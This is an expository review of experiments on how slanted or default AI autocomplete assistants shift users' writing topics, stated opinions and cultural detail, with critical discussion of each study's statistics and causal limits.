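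The 1,506 participants replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. 507 wrote unaided, 508 had the GPT-3 assistant whose suggestions favored social media, and 491 had the one whose suggestions opposed it. When participants with an assistant paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in the finished sentences.

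Without AI, people argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. They were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good with the positive assistant, and 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad with the critical one. These two ratios come from logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds, not of percentages. If these are odds ratios too, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, and the share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

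Some of this effect came from people accepting suggestions for convenience. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted the opinion in the text by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The comparison is rough, because an assistant can change how long someone writes. Still, about a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

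In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The positive assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, each less than half of the shift in the texts (0.5). People evidently wrote things they did not fully believe. Only 30% of those whose opinion the assistant contradicted found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 10% of those whose opinion it shared.

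This was one issue, and many people have no firm position on it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended the test to other issues, including whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who did not.

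The shift also appeared among participants who accepted no suggestions. These participants selected themselves, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 2023 claim of indirect influence. But here self-selection may have made the shift towards the AI's position harder to detect. In the companion study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that happened again, those who accepted nothing began further from the AI's position.

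Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some participants similar suggestions as static text, without an assistant, and this influenced attitudes less than the assistant did. According to the preprint's abstract, the assistant works partly by leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. The abstract of the journal version, which Jakesch reproduces in a publication list, gives a more cautious conclusion, that greater access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. That conclusion is safer because, unlike static text, an assistant interrupts people, responds to what they have typed, and offers to save them effort.

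Warning participants about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the shift. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a message about the AI's mistakes reduced the bias participants acquired from it when they classified tissue samples by the colour of their cells. Participants can check that kind of advice against the picture, while someone deciding what to think about the death penalty has no comparable way to check.

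### Reactive writing

In 2026, Bhat and colleagues returned to the question of topics, asking how suggestions come to influence what people write about. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with one of the two opinionated assistants. In each interview, the interviewer replayed the writing session, pausing when a suggestion appeared or when the writer accepted or edited one, and asked what the person had been thinking.

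Bhat and colleagues draw on these accounts to describe a three-stage process they call reactive writing. In the first stage, attention capture, a writer pauses to work out the next sentence, a suggestion appears at the cursor, and the writer reads it instead. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." The same person tried typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

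Agreement-governed inclusion comes next. The writer asks whether they agree with a suggestion, which is much easier to answer than the question they might have asked, what they themselves think. Several participants accepted sentences they would not have written, because nothing in them seemed wrong. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, since all of these were real problems.

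In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, the writer makes the idea their own by rewording it or adding an example from their life. Rejected suggestions can have an effect too. Two participants who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a counterargument, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Participants felt in control because they could change or delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

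This is a plausible account of how an assistant might influence someone who types every word themselves, but it rests on what 19 people remembered. The interviewer also stopped at each suggestion and asked what it had made the writer think, which invites writers to give the suggestion credit. The assistants were unusually pushy too, and three of the 19 people mostly found theirs intrusive.

### Counting topics in 1,291 sessions

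Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in the logs of the companion study, which record every suggestion and edit. To build a list of topics, they had GPT-3.5 propose up to three for each sentence in 30% of the material, which produced several thousand. Software grouped these into 40 clusters, which two researchers merged and split into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and isolation, and addiction and distraction. GPT-4o then divided each stretch of writing between two pauses into segments and gave each a topic. The researchers checked samples of the labels for plausibility but do not report a rate of agreement with human coders.

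People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished in only about 7.5% less time. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds of a session lasting roughly 250 seconds. The researchers estimated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the pauses of people writing unaided, so the assistant's users probably spent at least 37 more seconds reading and judging suggestions.

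The main results concern the link between the suggestions people saw on a topic and what they wrote about it:

| Measure | All text | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion seen about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for writing anything on a topic after seeing at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 | 1.65 |

Self-written text, which excludes accepted words, accounts for 1.95 of the 4.43 extra words, or 44%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares two such odds. If 10% of people who saw no suggestion about privacy mentioned privacy, their odds would be 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. An odds ratio of 3.97 would raise those odds to 0.44, which corresponds to about 31% of people. For self-written text, a ratio of 1.65 would raise 10% to about 15%.

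These numbers don't isolate the effect of a suggestion, because an assistant continues what the writer has already typed. If someone writes "My brother checks his phone every two minutes", the assistant may well add something about addiction. The log then contains a suggestion and an essay about addiction, although the writer chose the subject. Jakesch and colleagues gave the model hidden instructions that countered its tendency to follow the writer's opinion, but not its tendency to follow the writer's topic.

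Other features of the analysis could also inflate the numbers. The word counts cover the whole session, so they include what a person wrote about a topic before the first suggestion on it appeared. People who write longer essays also pause more often and see more suggestions. Some subjects, such as keeping in touch with friends, come up often in both human and machine writing about social media. The regressions, as Bhat and colleagues describe them, adjust for none of this. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal", and the 1.95 words are better understood as an association than as the number of words one suggestion adds.

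Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the main problem, because a writer's favourite subject cannot affect which assistant they get. Compared with people writing unaided, the critical assistant's users devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the positive assistant's users devoted more to global connections and to friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' text. The comparison with unaided writers, which the 2023 topic experiment lacked, suggests that assistants can add material on a topic as well as differ from one another.

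The comparison also has flaws. Bhat and colleagues dropped sessions with faulty logs or unusual writing and pause times, which left 1,291 of the original 1,506. This removed 9% of the unaided group but 17% of each assistant group, so the groups may have become less comparable, as may have happened with the exclusions in the 2023 experiment. The contrast between the two assistant groups is more reliable because they lost nearly equal shares. The researchers also labelled whole sentences in the unaided essays but shorter segments in the others.

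Topic and opinion are also hard to separate here. Anyone persuaded to argue against social media will naturally bring up addiction and bullying. The assistants may have changed people's topics only by changing which side they took, whereas Poddar and colleagues slanted the topic itself. Bhat and colleagues do report that topics with a larger share of the suggestions also had a larger share of the text people wrote themselves. But that analysis pools all 20 topics from both assistants, so popular subjects contribute to the result. A test of whether the same topic's share of self-written text differed between the assigned groups would be more informative, but they do not report one.

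A much smaller experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), also had each of its 47 participants write both with and without AI suggestions. It measured word overlap as the number of words a participant's text shared with the AI's, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. Overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108 when people saw the suggestion, a small and only just significant increase. Similarity in meaning did not rise significantly. In a creative task, where the AI offered prompts for ideas instead of a finished answer, only the tone moved significantly closer to the AI's. These results are weak support for the idea that people adopt the AI's subjects as well as its phrasing.

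Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 topic experiment, or the larger study that Poddar and colleagues asked for. The later work in Jakesch's publication list deals with opinions, the writing process and trust. None of it repeats the experiment with assistants slanted towards interests, work or hospitality.

### An assistant with no deliberate slant

Researchers gave all the assistants described so far a slant. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used GPT-4o without telling it to favour anything. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly assigned some people in each group to write with the assistant. Participants wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and composed an email asking their boss for leave. The first three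 tasks are close to self-presentation, although each question sets the broad subject.

GPT-4o's suggestions were still culturally slanted. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a writer had supplied some Indian context.

It is uncertain whether this changed people's choices. None of the 24 Indian participants writing alone chose sushi, compared with three of the 36 who had the assistant. The share choosing Christmas was nearly the same, at 12.5% without the assistant and 13.9% with it. The share choosing an Indian public figure was 54% without the assistant and 44% with it, but with groups this small the margin of error on that gap is about 26 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for strong conclusions. In the public-figure task, no Indian participant chose the first name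 the assistant had suggested. People who already know their answer may ignore the suggestion, which is a reason to doubt that a topic preference affects everything people might say about themselves equally.

The evidence on how people described their choices is stronger. Indian participants writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who used the assistant wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness in general. Their descriptions of biryani also had fewer regional details and more stock words such as "rich" and "aromatic".

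A computer measure of similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when people wrote with the assistant. The significance test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so it overstates the certainty of this result. A separate, more reassuring check used a program trained to tell Indian from American authors, which was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. Its accuracy also fell on the leave emails, which contain no foods or festivals. An ordinary assistant can apparently make people's writing more alike even when they keep their own subject.

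### Trust and self-perception

Poddar and colleagues had speculated that a change of topics might affect how much readers trust a writer. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that measured trust directly, with 1,637 people. Participants played trust games, in which one player typically risks money in the hope that the other will return a share. Before playing, they could write a message to encourage trust, and half had predictive text to help.

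Purcell and colleagues found that AI assistance had little effect on trust, whether or not the recipients knew about it. People produced equally persuasive messages in less time. According to the abstract, the assisted messages were slightly less authentic by a linguistic measure but warmer. This is evidence against a general fear that AI help erodes trust, but it doesn't show what happens when an assistant pushes hosts towards hobbies and away from hospitality. The study tested ordinary help with a single message, and a guest choosing a home has more at stake than a player in a short game.

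The other speculation was that people might come to see themselves differently. Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*. They asked 462 people to write a summary for LinkedIn and measured their locus of control before and afterwards. Locus of control is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Participants wrote alone, with default GPT-4, or with one of two slanted versions. One version told stories in an active first-person voice to emphasise personal control, and the other used an impersonal, factual style to emphasise outside forces.

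The slant could end up in a profile. One unemployed participant's summary included the sentence "External factors have significantly influenced my career trajectory." Fu and colleagues give this as an example and did not count how often such sentences appeared.

The survey answers of the groups with AI did not differ significantly from those of the group without it. The main finding is that sense of control rose by 0.048 points on a five-point scale among employed participants and fell by 0.03 among those without a job. The researchers could not assign employment at random, and the averages include people who wrote without AI. Describing one's career may feel different to someone looking for work, whether or not they use an assistant. Fu and colleagues conclude that AI has the power to influence "how we see ourselves", but their comparison with unaided writers does not support that.
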